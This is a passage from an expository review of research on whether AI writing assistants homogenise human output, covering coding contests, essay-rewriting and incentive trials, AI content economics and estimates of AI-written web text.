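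The model could restore the variety by picking at random from all the tastes that fit the prompt. The texts would then have a variance of 1 again, but the average squared error would double, from 0.8 to 1.6 when v = 4. Readers would see a livelier feed, but each writer would get a post that suited them less, because the added variety would be unrelated to their own taste. Averaging is a sensible response to a vague request if the aim is to please the person who made it.

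Metaphors have no midpoint, so the best guess is the most common choice. If users are like the hundred writers from earlier, 40 of whom chose a river, a model that always writes about a river will match a user's choice 40 per cent of the time. If it picks each metaphor as often as the writers did, it will match only about 25 per cent of the time. Always choosing the river therefore suits more users, but it gives every user the same metaphor.

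Only more information from the user can improve both the fit and the variety of the texts. In this calculation, reducing v from 4 to 1 raises the variance of the texts from 0.2 to 0.5 and cuts the error from 0.8 to 0.5.

### The number 42

If people get the model's default wherever they give no instructions, their work should become more alike in the details they don't care about and stay varied in the ones they do. Gordon Burtch of Boston University found a pattern like this in computer code. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026), Burtch analysed 61,565 public submissions from 2019 to mid-2026 to 285 contests on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate machine-learning model for a given problem.

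Many of these programs set a random seed, a number that makes a computer's random draws repeatable. Programmers generally regard the value as unimportant, and many choose 42 as a joke, because it is the answer to the ultimate question in Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. The share of seeded submissions that used 42 was rising by about 0.3 percentage points a month before ChatGPT's release and about 1.2 points a month afterwards, as people began to write code with AI. It reached 91.9 per cent in May 2026.

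Burtch then compared whole programs within each contest, after removing comments and masking the seeds. One measure compared wording, using counts of the words and symbols in the code. The other compared approach, using embeddings from a code-search model that, in tests, grouped programs by method even when the variable names differed. The average distance in wording was flat at about 0.78 before ChatGPT, then fell by 0.0017 a month, a total drop of roughly 0.07 by mid-2026. The distance in approach showed no statistically significant change.

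Contestants' code converged mainly in variable names, the choice of libraries, and the routine steps of loading, rearranging and plotting data, but not in the commands that call machine-learning algorithms. The result also held among contestants who had been submitting since before ChatGPT, so newcomers who relied heavily on AI don't explain it.

Burtch suggests that contestants tell the assistant which algorithm to use but not what to call the variables. Their submissions therefore stay diverse except in the choices they delegate, which converge on the model's defaults. The thousand job-changers may do much the same, each supplying a different employer and job title but letting the assistant decide the opening, structure and closing thanks.

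This is a plausible reading of the pattern, but Burtch could not check which choices the contestants had specified without seeing their prompts. The data are also observational, and other things changed after 2022. To connect the trend to AI more directly, Burtch trained a program to recognise machine-written comments. Submissions with the most AI-like comments were 12.5 percentage points more likely to use 42 than those with the least, after accounting for differences between contestants and between contests.

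The finding that approaches stayed diverse is less certain than the finding about wording. The margin of error on the monthly trend in the diversity of approaches runs from a fall of 0.0021 to a rise of 0.0006, so it includes a decline as steep as the one in wording. Approaches were also slightly more similar in contests with more AI use, though the difference was about half as large as for wording. AI may have made approaches slightly less diverse, but by too little for this study to detect over time.

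It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond contests. Kaggle rewards people for beating everyone else, so they have a reason to keep control of their strategy. Burtch expects more convergence in routine work, where a developer who wants a bug fixed may not care how it is done. The distinction is even less clear in prose, because a change in wording can change the meaning, and the phrasing may be most of what a reader notices in a job announcement.

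### Whether richer prompts help

How much this matters in practice depends on how often people revise. Castro and colleagues derive the amount of revision from their assumptions instead of measuring it. Burtch cites research by Jahani and colleagues, which found that people adapt their prompts as models improve, especially when a task has a clear goal and quick feedback. A coding contest with a public scoreboard has both. Someone announcing a new job has no score to improve and may never learn that a different draft would have been better received.

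Even when people write longer prompts, the result depends on what they add. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini rewrite 1,375 student essays, on either car-free cities or the US Electoral College, using three different prompts for each essay. One prompt was only to improve the essay, and another was to rewrite it in the model's own way. The most detailed prompt was to strengthen the argument, add counterarguments with rebuttals, and improve the links between paragraphs, while keeping the student's perspective. GPT-5 then scored every essay on several features. The table shows how the variance of those scores changed from the students' originals.

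| Feature | "Improve" | "Rewrite in your own way" | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links between ideas | −78% | −69% | −68% |
| Originality of structure | −36% | −52% | −29% |
| Depth of argument | −47% | −52% | +89% |
| Number of viewpoints | +30% | +46% | +4% |

With the detailed prompt, the essays varied more in depth than the students' own, whereas the other two prompts roughly halved the variance. Inoshita and colleagues conclude that homogenisation is "not an intrinsic property of AI but a function of interaction design". Their results for cohesion, the links between ideas, contradict this, because the variance fell by more than two thirds with every prompt. Most teachers would welcome the convergence under the simplest prompt, which raised the average score of the least cohesive third of the essays from 2.09 to 4.07 on a five-point scale, and that of the most cohesive third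 from 3.49 to 4.12.

The scores also measure sameness only indirectly, since two essays can both get a 3 for depth while making different arguments. The 89 per cent increase starts from a low base, because the students' arguments were nearly all shallow.

The researchers applied each prompt to every essay without involving the students, so even the detailed prompt contained no information about what a particular student wanted. Only the essay itself did. This may be the main limit on prompt advice in general. If a thousand people copy the same elaborate instructions from a guide, those instructions give the model no information about what each person wants. In Castro and colleagues' terms, a prompt preserves variety only to the extent that it conveys how one user differs from the next.

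The detailed prompt took extra effort, but the essays it produced scored lower for quality than those GPT-5-mini rewrote in its own way, averaging 4.23 out of 6 compared with 4.74. The originals averaged 2.69. GPT-5, which scored the essays, may favour text from a related model, but a student who trusted its scores would learn to delegate as much as possible.

### Showing people how common an answer is

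Users might delegate less if they could see that everyone else was getting the same draft. *Seeing the Hivemind* (Khan and Wester, 2026) describes a tool that sends a model the same prompt twelve times and plots the answers on a map, marking in yellow the zone where they cluster. Users can then move a slider to get answers further from that zone.

Sixteen people who used AI for creative tasks each rated answers from four versions of the system without knowing which was which. Eleven said they would use the answers furthest from the yellow zone for at least two of the three tasks, while three said the same of the ordinary answers. Participants also rated the more distant answers as more useful and more coherent. The difference in perceived originality was small enough to be due to chance.

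Participants saw the map only after rating the answers. Before anyone explained it, Khan and Wester asked them what the yellow zone meant. Four people correctly said it showed where similar answers clustered, but six thought it marked the best answers. This looks like the tendency to treat a preset option as a recommendation, and it suggests a badly labelled map could push people towards the most common answer.

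After the explanation, half of the participants picked the most divergent version as one they would want for creative work, and only one picked the ordinary version. By then they knew what the tool was for, which may have swayed them. They were also choosing between systems rather than deciding whether to keep a draft of their own, so the study offers only indirect evidence about what people would publish. One participant asked, "Why would I write a story that 500 other people already did!" but also said they would always choose coherence over creativity.

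## What changes when the reward or the model changes

People who say they would always choose coherence over creativity might choose differently if they were rewarded for originality. Experiments can test this by changing the reward while everyone uses the same model, or by changing the model while everyone does the same task.

Much of this research builds on two experiments from 2024. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked people to write short stories and let some of them get ideas from a language model. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as more creative, better written and more enjoyable, especially when the writer was less creative to begin with. But those stories were also more alike than the ones people wrote alone, even though the model supplied only ideas and the writers had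 to develop them.

That experiment couldn't show whether a different model would have had the same effect. Vishakh Padmakumar and He He tested this in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2024). People wrote argumentative essays alone, with suggestions from the base model GPT-3, or with suggestions from InstructGPT, a version OpenAI had trained on human feedback. Essays written with InstructGPT were more alike than those people wrote alone, while GPT-3 made no significant difference. Most of the extra similarity came from the text InstructGPT contributed, and the parts people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before. Both models are now old, but later researchers also found less variety in the output of assistants than in that of base models. The experiment shows that this loss of variety can carry over into texts that people help to write.

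### The average effect

De Rooij and Biskjaer's meta-analysis, *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (2026), pooled 61 results from 19 studies that compared people working with and without generative AI. It found that AI made different people's work more alike. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an average effect of 0.334 standard deviations.

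That is a small effect. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a random text written with AI would have a higher score than a random unaided one about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if AI made no difference. Nobody would notice this from two posts, but De Rooij and Biskjaer argue that it matters because so many people use similar systems.

An earlier meta-analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), found a much larger loss of diversity, 0.863 standard deviations, which corresponds to about 73 per cent. But it included only six comparisons, and its margin of error ran from 0.40 to 1.33, so the later estimate is probably more accurate.

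The effect also depends on the task. Dolan (2026) reports in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that de Rooij and Biskjaer sorted the studies in the preprint into open-ended creativity tests, idea generation, writing and visual art. Convergence was strongest in idea generation, where people solved a defined problem such as improving public transport. It was weaker when they listed uses for a paperclip. People may rely more on a model's suggestions when a problem is more narrowly defined. Some studies also found that people's ideas stayed more alike on new tasks after they stopped using AI, but there are too few of these studies to be confident.

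An average over 19 studies also combines different models, levels of effort and reasons to be original, so we can't tell from it what would happen if one of these changed.

### Paying people to be original

Participants in an experiment who have nothing to gain from standing out may accept the AI's first suggestion to finish quickly. Jo and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* that such experiments could exaggerate how much AI homogenises writing when the stakes are higher. They ran two preregistered trials. In one, 200 people each wrote a short story of 250 to 350 words, and in the other, 400 people each wrote a pitch of 100 to 125 words for a digital camera. A randomly chosen half of the participants in each trial had a chat window with GPT-5 mini. They had to use it at least once but could ignore what it wrote.

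Half of the people with AI, and half of those without it, expected a bonus for originality. Only the most original entries would earn it, so participants had to differ from one another. The others expected a bonus for technical quality, which anyone could earn by meeting a fixed standard. For stories, the standard covered organisation, grammar, spelling and punctuation. For pitches, it covered clear writing and accurate facts about the camera. (Jo and Raghavan eventually paid everyone the same bonus, but the participants didn't know this while they were writing.)

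The two groups received different instructions as well as different promises of payment. In the story trial, the originality group was told to imagine a competition with thousands of entries, where the goal was to stand out. The quality group was told to imagine the first assignment in a writing class. So the trials can't show whether the promised payment would have had the same effect without the request to be different.

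Among people with the chat window, 91 per cent in the story trial and 83 per cent in the camera trial asked for at least one complete draft. Many of the drafted stories began with "I woke up in". On average, the first AI drafts were 43 per cent more similar to one another than the finished texts were on embedding measures, and 36 per cent more similar on measures of shared wording, so participants clearly changed a good deal.

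Some sameness remained. Jo and Raghavan used seven embedding models to compare texts written with and without AI under both rewards in both trials. The AI-assisted texts were significantly more alike in 19 of the 28 comparisons. By the end of the story trial, the difference in shared wording had almost disappeared, but most of the embedding measures still showed a difference. People seem to have changed the phrasing of their stories more thoroughly than the structure and style.

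Rewarding originality made the AI-assisted camera pitches more varied on six of the seven embedding measures. In the story trial, which had half as many participants, most estimates also showed an increase in variety, but one small enough to be due to chance. The reward made less difference to people writing without AI, increasing the variety of their pitches on three of the seven measures and hardly affecting their stories.

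The table shows how much AI raised the average similarity of the camera pitches under each reward.

| Type of embedding measure | Reward for quality | Reward for originality |
|---|---|---|
| Four general-purpose measures | 0.060 to 0.117 | 0.020 to 0.034 |
| Style, designed to identify authors | 0.202 | 0.186 |
| Style, designed for social media | 0.072 | 0.052 |
| Byte by byte | 0.001 | 0.020 |

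When originality earned a bonus, the effect of AI shrank by about two thirds to four fifths on the general-purpose measures, but much less on the two style measures. Writers with and without AI both varied their style more for the bonus, by similar amounts, so the gap between them remained. Jo and Raghavan treat the comparison between the two rewards as exploratory, and the difference was significant on only three of the seven measures.

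The reward mostly affected what people did after they saw a draft. The first AI drafts of the pitches were about equally alike under both rewards on nearly all the measures. According to one common embedding model, these drafts were more alike than unaided pitches, and the finished pitches kept about 68 per cent of that extra similarity when the reward was for quality and about 19 per cent when it was for originality. Each figure has a margin of error of more than 20 percentage points.

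Much of the recovered variety probably came from people's own editing. Jo and Raghavan calculated how much of each finished text repeated the model's output word for word, leaving out phrases the user had typed first. For the pitches, the median was 87 per cent in the quality group and 67 per cent in the originality group. The originality group put barely any more effort into prompting. In the story trial, people seeking the originality bonus spent up to 50 per cent longer writing prompts, without a matching gain in variety.

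Story writers who copied less AI text than the median produced stories about as varied as those written without AI, while heavier copiers' stories were more alike. But people chose how much to copy, and those who copied little may have started with more ideas of their own. Many heavy copiers still described adapting the text to their own voice, so writers' feeling that a text is their own is a poor guide to how distinctive it is.

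Experience with AI didn't reduce copying either. On a scale from 0 to 4, the heavier copiers in the story trial rated their familiarity with AI writing at 1.84 on average, compared with 1.26 for the lighter copiers. The camera trial had a similar gap. Experienced users sent more prompts, but Jo and Raghavan saw no substantial difference in how sophisticated the prompts were. These users may have had a goal the researchers didn't measure, such as saving effort. Still, the result gives little reason to hope that people will write more distinctively once they are used to the tools.

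The originality reward modestly lowered technical quality, as scored by the language model GPT-6 Luna. AI raised the quality scores under both rewards. Pitches written for the originality bonus were still more varied when Jo and Raghavan compared only pitches with the same quality score, so weaker writing does not fully explain the added variety.

The scoring deliberately ignored creativity, and a camera pitch had to cover the colours, battery life, zoom and video speed for full marks. A pitch that left out the battery life to make room for an unusual story would lose marks, even if customers preferred it. Having to include the same facts could also have made the pitches in the quality group more alike. But among people writing without AI, the general-purpose measures showed no significant difference between the two rewards, so the shared facts can't be the whole explanation.

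### One assistant or two

Another way to change the model's contribution is to give people more than one assistant. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026) analysed essays by 247 people who wrote alone, with either ChatGPT or Claude, or with both. The assistants gave short comments instead of writing drafts, and when both were present, they had different roles. For a creative essay, one commented on imagination and voice and the other on structure. For an argumentative essay, one raised counterarguments and the other commented on logic and evidence.

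The researchers used a language model to extract three to five main points from each essay, then measured how similar the points were across essays. The average similarity was 0.735 for people writing alone, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two. People's ideas were slightly more alike with one assistant and about as varied with two as when they wrote alone, though the difference between one assistant and two was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.065). Essay quality improved with either one or two assistants.

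Even if the difference is real, the second model may not have caused it. Only the paired assistants had specialised roles. People with one assistant were randomly given ChatGPT or Claude, so that group as a whole was already drawing on both models. The roles, or the need to weigh two sets of advice, are more likely explanations. People with two assistants also felt overwhelmed or confused more often, and some may have followed less of the advice.

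*Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) also reports that giving AI assistants varied personas made people's ideas less alike, although the evidence is a consistent pattern across several analyses rather than a single decisive test. Giving assistants different instructions may do more to vary ideas than using assistants from different companies, which would fit Wenger and Kenett's finding that unrelated models give similar answers.

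### When a person contributes

In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) kept the model the same and varied the stage at which people took part. In each chain of contributors, one planned a story and another wrote a draft, which then went through two rounds of review and revision. In the mixed chains, people did one kind of work and GPT-4 Turbo did the rest. Diversity is again 1 minus the average similarity, here between stories written from the same prompt.

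Stories from all-human chains had an average diversity of 0.53, compared with 0.19 for all-AI chains. When people only reviewed the story, the final versions scored 0.21, barely above the all-AI average. Diversity was 0.28 when people wrote the first draft, 0.36 when they planned the story and 0.40 when they revised it.

Reviewers had little influence because they could only comment, and the AI reviser often made little use of their comments. People who wrote the first draft added more variety, but later AI revisions removed some of it. Diversity fell less between the first draft and the final version in chains with a human plan (0.04) than in those with a human draft (0.076).

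The human revisers had an advantage because no AI changed the text after them and because people revised each story twice but planned it only once. Their stories had the lowest average creativity rating (4.54 out of 7) and the stories that people had only reviewed had the highest (5.33), but the differences between the four roles were small enough to be due to chance.

An analysis of the all-human and all-AI chains suggests why a story changes so much when a person revises it. Paraphrases made up 44 per cent of the AI's changes and additions, so its stories kept much the same plot in new words. People were more likely than the AI to remove parts of the story or give them a different purpose.

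Someone writing a post about changing jobs does something like planning when they tell the assistant what happened at the interview and why it mattered. If they instead read the finished draft and ask for a warmer tone, which is more like reviewing, the post may remain much like everyone else's.

The size of the gap between people and AI in this experiment is less reliable than the ranking of the roles. GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, and the researchers used a temperature of 0.5 and the same random seed for every story, which probably made its stories more alike. With a temperature of 1 and a new seed each time, the all-AI stories varied more, but still less than the human ones.

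### Changes outside the laboratory

Participants in these trials wrote for researchers, not for readers they knew or customers they wanted. Natural experiments, in which an outside event changes people's access to AI, can show what happens in ordinary use. Italy provided one when it banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns from 31 March to 28 April 2023. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, uses the ban to study companies' market value.

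The same approach works for text. A researcher could collect social media posts by restaurants in Italy and in France, where ChatGPT remained available, and calculate

*effect of the ban = change in similarity in Italy − change in similarity in France*

Suppose the average similarity of the Italian posts fell from 0.60 to 0.57 during the ban, while that of the French posts rose from 0.60 to 0.61. The estimated effect would be −0.03 − 0.01, or −0.04. Subtracting the French change removes anything that affected both countries, such as Easter promotions. If the Italian posts became more alike again in May, ChatGPT would be a likely cause.

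Even a clear result of this kind would not settle the dispute between the two explanations. A ban removes both the model and the chance to publish its first draft unchanged, so researchers can estimate the effect of access to ChatGPT but not how much of it comes from the model's narrowness and how much from users' lack of effort. A month is also short, and some people could have got around the block.

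College admissions are a useful case because applicants have a strong reason to stand out. In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues designed four natural experiments using personal statements from 372,793 applicants. They hypothesise that language models make wording more varied but the underlying ideas more alike. If so, counting words would miss the convergence, as it largely did for the finished stories in Jo and Raghavan's trial. But Jo and Raghavan cite research by Lee and colleagues that found admissions essays converging in surface features of their language. Competition for places evidently doesn't prevent every kind of convergence, perhaps because applicants never see one another's essays.

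People may also get too little feedback to change their habits. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) reports that adding an AI writing tool to a petition website changed the petitions but not their outcomes. If AI text neither helps nor harms a petition, the person writing it has no practical reason to prefer or avoid the default.

De Rooij and Biskjaer's meta-analysis included a few real-world studies, some of which compared essays or artworks from before and after AI tools became common. According to Dolan, the real-world studies showed a small but significant loss of diversity. Many other things changed over the same years, so before-and-after comparisons are weaker evidence about causes than the trials, but they suggest that the effect also occurs outside the laboratory.

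### Why the causes have no fixed shares

If the effect of the model and the effect of its users depend on each other, we can't attribute, say, 60 per cent of the sameness to the model and 40 per cent to its users, even with better data. The invented scores below show why. Higher scores mean that the finished texts are more alike.

| | High effort | Low effort |
|---|---|---|
| Varied model | 10 | 14 |
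| Narrow model | 16 | 30 |

Replacing the varied model with the narrow one makes the texts 6 points more alike if people make an effort and 16 points if they don't. Careful writers rewrite much of the narrow model's output, while careless writers with a varied model publish first drafts that already differ. The texts become very alike only when people accept first drafts that are nearly the same.

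The score rises by 20 points, from 10 in the best case to 30 in the worst. If the model changes first, it adds 6 points and low effort then adds 14, so the model seems responsible for 30 per cent of the rise. If effort changes first, it adds 4 points and the narrow model then adds 16, so the model seems responsible for 80 per cent. Both calculations are correct, and the texts provide no basis for choosing between the two orders.

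The rise can also be written as

*20 = 6 (narrow model alone) + 4 (low effort alone) + 10 (both together)*

Half of the 20-point rise, known as the interaction, appears only when both causes are present. Dividing the interaction equally would attribute 11 points to the model and 9 to effort, but these shares don't match how much changing either one would lower the score. Starting from 30, a varied model would lower the score by 16, and greater effort would lower it by 14. These reductions add up to more than 20 because both include the same 10-point interaction.

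Critics of the models and critics of their users can therefore each claim to have found the main cause. In the worst case, fixing the model would remove 80 per cent of the additional sameness, and fixing users' effort would remove 70 per cent. These figures add up to more than 100 per cent, so the 80 per cent for the model does not mean that users' effort matters for only the other 20.

An experiment's estimate of the model's effect therefore depends on who takes part. If texts were compared only with others written with the same effort, the same narrow model would add 14 points on average if 80 per cent of writers made little effort, but 8 if only 20 per cent did. Haase and colleagues' percentages for prompts and models likewise depend on which ones they chose.

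Jo and Raghavan's camera trial is a real example of such an interaction. On one general-purpose measure, AI raised similarity by 0.117 when the reward was for quality and by 0.030 when it was for originality. But the trial compared AI with no AI, rather than a narrow model with a varied one. It used GPT-5 mini throughout, and Padmakumar and He, who did change the model, kept the reward the same.

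A trial could fill in all four cells of the table by giving some writers a standard assistant and others an assistant designed to offer each user a different kind of draft, and rewarding half of each group for originality and half for meeting a fixed standard. An employer whose staff rush their posts could then use the low-effort column to judge whether a more varied assistant was worth buying, and a teacher whose students already revise carefully could use the other column.

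## How cheap production and platform payments multiply similar text

In most of these experiments, each person wrote one text. Outside them, people also choose how many texts to publish, and AI has made publishing another almost free. This choice explains much of the complaint that AI text is everywhere. It also affects how similar texts are, because when a text is profitable only if it costs very little to produce, revising it would cost more than it earns.

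### When one more text pays

A publisher gains from adding a text whenever the text's expected revenue exceeds the cost of producing it (its marginal cost). Suppose an article on how long boiled eggs keep will earn $1 from advertising. If it takes $50 of a writer's time, the publisher loses $49, and even a content farm paying $15 an article would have lost money on it. If a model writes it with 5 cents of computing, the publisher gains 95 cents.

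Suppose the publisher has 11,100 ideas for articles, most of them worth very little.

| Expected revenue per article | Number of ideas | Profit per article at a cost of $50 | Profit per article at a cost of 5 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 100 | $50 | $99.95 |
| $10 | 1,000 | −$40 | $9.95 |
| $1 | 10,000 | −$49 | $0.95 |

The publisher produces 100 articles with human writers and all 11,100 with the model, although reader demand for them hasn't risen.

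Publishers have little reason to edit, for the same financial reasons. Ten minutes of an editor's time at $30 an hour costs $5, which is more than a $1 article earns. The publisher will probably edit the articles worth $100 and post the other 99 per cent as the model wrote them, with all its defaults. *Better Technology, Worse Motivation* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar choice among professional illustrators. AI sped up their early progress but reduced what further effort added, and a significant number gave up some final quality to save time.

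### Where the revenue comes from

*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) looked for websites that consist mostly of machine-written text and examined how they make money. In a broad sample of the web, about 80 per cent of these sites had a clear financial reason to attract visitors, such as advertisements or a service to sell, compared with 60 per cent of other sites. Many of the machine-written sites belonged to ordinary businesses, including plumbers and clinics.

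The largest group of sites paid through a single account with AdSense, Google's advertising service, had 18 sites. Each site covered a narrow subject, such as eggs, and credited every article to a single fictitious author with an AI-generated portrait. Together they held more than 290,000 posts. At the invented prices above, 290,000 posts would cost $14.5 million with human writers and $14,500 with a model.

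Many visitors reach sites like these through search engines. In 2025, He and Govindan ran 10,000 how-to searches on Bing, and 44 per cent returned at least one mostly machine-written site in the top ten results. Bing ranked these sites almost as high as others. The sites also made less effort to keep their readers, with only 3 per cent having links for subscriptions or donations, compared with 9 per cent of other sites. Publishers that earn their money from single visits may not notice when they bore readers, because they don't lose subscription income as a result.

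Some text earns money without any readers. Another 32 sites had identical designs and no advertisements, but all linked to customers of SAPE, a Russian network that sells links to site owners who want a higher search ranking.

Creators on social media and video platforms usually earn a share of the revenue their posts attract. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) puts the platform's typical commission at 30 to 45 per cent. A post that brings in $1 would leave its creator 55 to 70 cents, still many times the cost of generating it.

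Books can work the same way. *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) mentions a service that promises a "fully formatted, human-level book in under 30 minutes". It also cites Tim Boucher, who has written hundreds of books with AI and reports earning thousands of dollars from them. That may be only tens of dollars per book, which would be a poor return on months of writing but a reasonable one on an afternoon's.

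### How much text is AI-generated

Researchers estimate the amount of AI text with detectors, programs that look for patterns typical of language models. Detectors miss some AI text and wrongly flag some human text, so

*share flagged = true share × share of AI text caught + (1 − true share) × share of human text wrongly flagged*

Suppose a detector flags 10 per cent of all pages, including 1 per cent of those written by people. The true share of AI-generated pages is about 10 per cent if the detector catches 90 per cent of them, but about 18 per cent if it catches only half.

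*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) corrected for both kinds of error. The study sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and used two detectors. It estimated their error rates from texts of known origin and pages archived before ChatGPT, which should contain hardly any AI writing. The Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) used the same archive and one of the same detectors but reported the uncorrected share of pages flagged. Reimers and Waldfogel ran 1,000-word previews of about 48,000 randomly chosen Amazon ebooks through a commercial detector.

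| Texts | Share with AI text | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages in all languages, August 2026 (Visokay and colleagues) | 24% | Depends on estimated error rates; includes pages that AI only edited |
| English web pages, July 2026 (Bestvater and colleagues) | 10% | No correction for detector errors |
| The same, published since ChatGPT's release | Over a third | As above; also depends on dating pages correctly |
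| Websites from January to July 2026 (He and Govindan) | 21% | Counts only mostly machine-written sites; misses text from many newer models |
| US newspaper articles, summer 2025 (Russell and colleagues) | 9% | Includes articles that are only partly AI-written |
| New Amazon ebooks, late 2025 (Reimers and Waldfogel) | Over 60% | Judges a whole book by its preview |

The two estimates for web pages are further apart than they look, because Visokay and colleagues' figure for pages entirely in English is 33 per cent, more than three times Pew's. The correction for missed text probably explains some of the gap. Different rules about which pages to include and how much AI editing counts may also contribute. Visokay and colleagues' overall estimate has a margin of error of less than a percentage point either side, but that margin can't cover every such choice, so the share of the English web that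 AI helped to write by mid-2026 could be a tenth or a third.

Pew Research Center also ran 62,370 pages through a second, commercial detector from the same company, which agreed with the first in 96 per cent of cases. But both detectors label most pages human, so they would agree on about 90 per cent by chance. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.61 out of 1. That is good enough to follow a trend, but not to conclude that a particular page was AI-generated.

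The studies agree more on where AI text appears. Both web studies found far more of it on .com sites than on government and university sites. In Visokay and colleagues' data, about four fifths of the growth since 2021 came from the sites with the fewest important links to them, such as those of small businesses and local organisations. On the most prominent sites, 12 per cent of pages contained AI text. Someone who mostly reads well-known sites will therefore see less of it than the overall figure suggests.

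The evidence is less clear on whether the growth is slowing. Visokay and colleagues found that AI's share of all pages rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025 and by 8.1 points a year afterwards. But they cite figures from Graphite, a search-marketing company, in which AI's share of newly published English articles levelled off from early 2025. AI's share of all pages can keep rising after its share of new articles levels off, because old pages remain in the archive, but this alone wouldn't make it rise faster. One possible explanation is that detectors miss text from newer models. He and Govindan generated 67 websites with a commercial site builder in September 2026, and their method identified none of them.

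Amazon's counts of new ebooks provide an unusually good check on the book estimate. They rose from about 100,000 a month before mid-2022 to over 300,000 in late 2025. If AI accounts for all the growth, it accounts for about two thirds of the new total, close to what the detector found. The growth seems confined to self-published ebooks, because neither US copyright registrations nor new ISBNs, the identifiers that publishers buy for their books, showed a similar jump.

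### Publishing for career credit

People also publish in bulk when nobody pays them for it. arXiv is a free online archive where scientists post papers, often before a journal has reviewed them. It has no advertisements and doesn't pay authors, but a longer list of papers can help a researcher get a job, a grant or a promotion. The break-even rule still applies, except that the researcher weighs career benefits against time instead of revenue against money spent.

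arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, the archive's own announcement of a new limit. From 1 October, each person could submit only two papers a month. Boboris explains that there used to be a practical limit on how fast anyone could produce independent papers, and that AI has put that limit in doubt. The September submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets, about one for every four or five papers. Authors do not bear this cost, so they have no reason to count it when deciding whether to submit another paper.

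闻乐 (2026), a reporter for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, adds that a rejected paper still counts as one of the month's two submissions. arXiv had complained of thin papers and "salami papers", in which researchers split one piece of work into several. Papers split from the same study will resemble one another, and an author limited to two submissions a month has a reason to combine them.

Telescoper (2026), a science blogger, pointed out that the cap applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to its co-authors. Five colleagues who take turns could still submit ten joint papers a month. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv received about 42,000 papers in October, slightly more than in September. One month is too little to judge the policy, since the total might have risen further without it. The totals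 also don't show that papers have become more alike, because AI can help researchers finish good work faster.

Amazon has a limit too, but it lets one author upload three books a day, or more than a thousand a year.

### Why more text makes sameness easier to notice

Publishing more texts gives readers many more chances to notice a match, even if the texts are no more similar on average. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of texts, so 100 job announcements form 4,950 pairs and 1,000 form 499,500. If one pair in 10,000 is similar enough for a reader to notice, the expected number of noticeable matches rises from about 0.5 to 50.

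This applies only to texts that the same person reads. Someone who reads 100 posts a day sees 4,950 pairs, however many posts the platform holds. AI's share of those 100 posts does matter. If AI writes 10 per cent of them, both posts are AI-written in about 1 per cent of pairs. If it writes half, that rises to about 25 per cent of pairs.

The well-known construction "it's not just X, it's Y", for example, has spread quickly. Bestvater and colleagues found that its rate on pages published since ChatGPT's release rose from 0.87 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 2.36 in early 2026. In 100 pages of 500 words each, a reader would have met it about 4 times in 2023 and 12 times in 2026. If each use was on a different page, the number of pairs of pages sharing the construction rose from 6 to 66. Most pages still don't contain it, but a regular reader will soon recognise it.

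### When markets reward difference

Competition should push sellers toward variety, since a seller whose product is like everyone else's has to share the customers. Suppose eight sellers can each write about one of two topics. The first is worth $10 in total and the second $6, and the sellers who choose a topic split its value equally.

If five sellers choose the first topic and three choose the second, each earns $2. Nobody gains by switching, because a fourth seller on the second topic would earn $1.50 and a sixth on the first would earn $1.67. If all eight choose the first topic, each earns $1.25, and the first to leave would earn $6. So the sellers spread out even if none of them cares about variety.

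Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, proves a general version of this for people using AI. In the theory, a text is worth less to its producer when more competitors make the same type, and stronger competition leads to more variety. But the market still provides less variety than would be best for everyone. If the example had a third topic worth $1, no seller earning $2 from another topic would switch to it, even though the switch would raise the total value of the topics covered from $16 to $17.

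The theory also assumes that users can make a single model's answers more or less varied but can't change which answers are more likely. If the model is more likely to pick the $6 topic, the best its users can do is choose each topic about half the time. With four sellers on each, the $6 topic pays each seller $1.50 and the other pays $2.50, so a seller whose model is more likely to pick the other topic would earn more. A model that looks mediocre on its own can therefore be valuable because rivals don't use it.

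Raghavan tested these ideas by having language models play Scattergories, a game in which players name, say, a fish beginning with S and score only if nobody else gives the same answer. The best model depended on the strength of the competition. Rewording the prompt barely changed which answers a model favoured, but switching models could change them a great deal. Wenger and Kenett found that models from different companies gave similar answers, which seems to contradict this. Both findings could be right, because answers from two models can differ more than one model's answers to two prompts and still be much more alike than answers from two people.

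The theory assumes that producers want the same thing from the model and lose out when they resemble one another. Neither assumption always holds for people posting about a new job, most of whom aren't competing for the same readers. Even where competition works as described, cheap production can outweigh its effect. Suppose anyone can enter the market, so that new articles keep appearing until each earns only what it costs to make.

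| Topic | Total value | Articles at a cost of $2 each | Articles at a cost of 5 cents each |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $10 | 5 | 200 |
| Second | $6 | 3 | 120 |
| Third | $1 | 0 | 20 |

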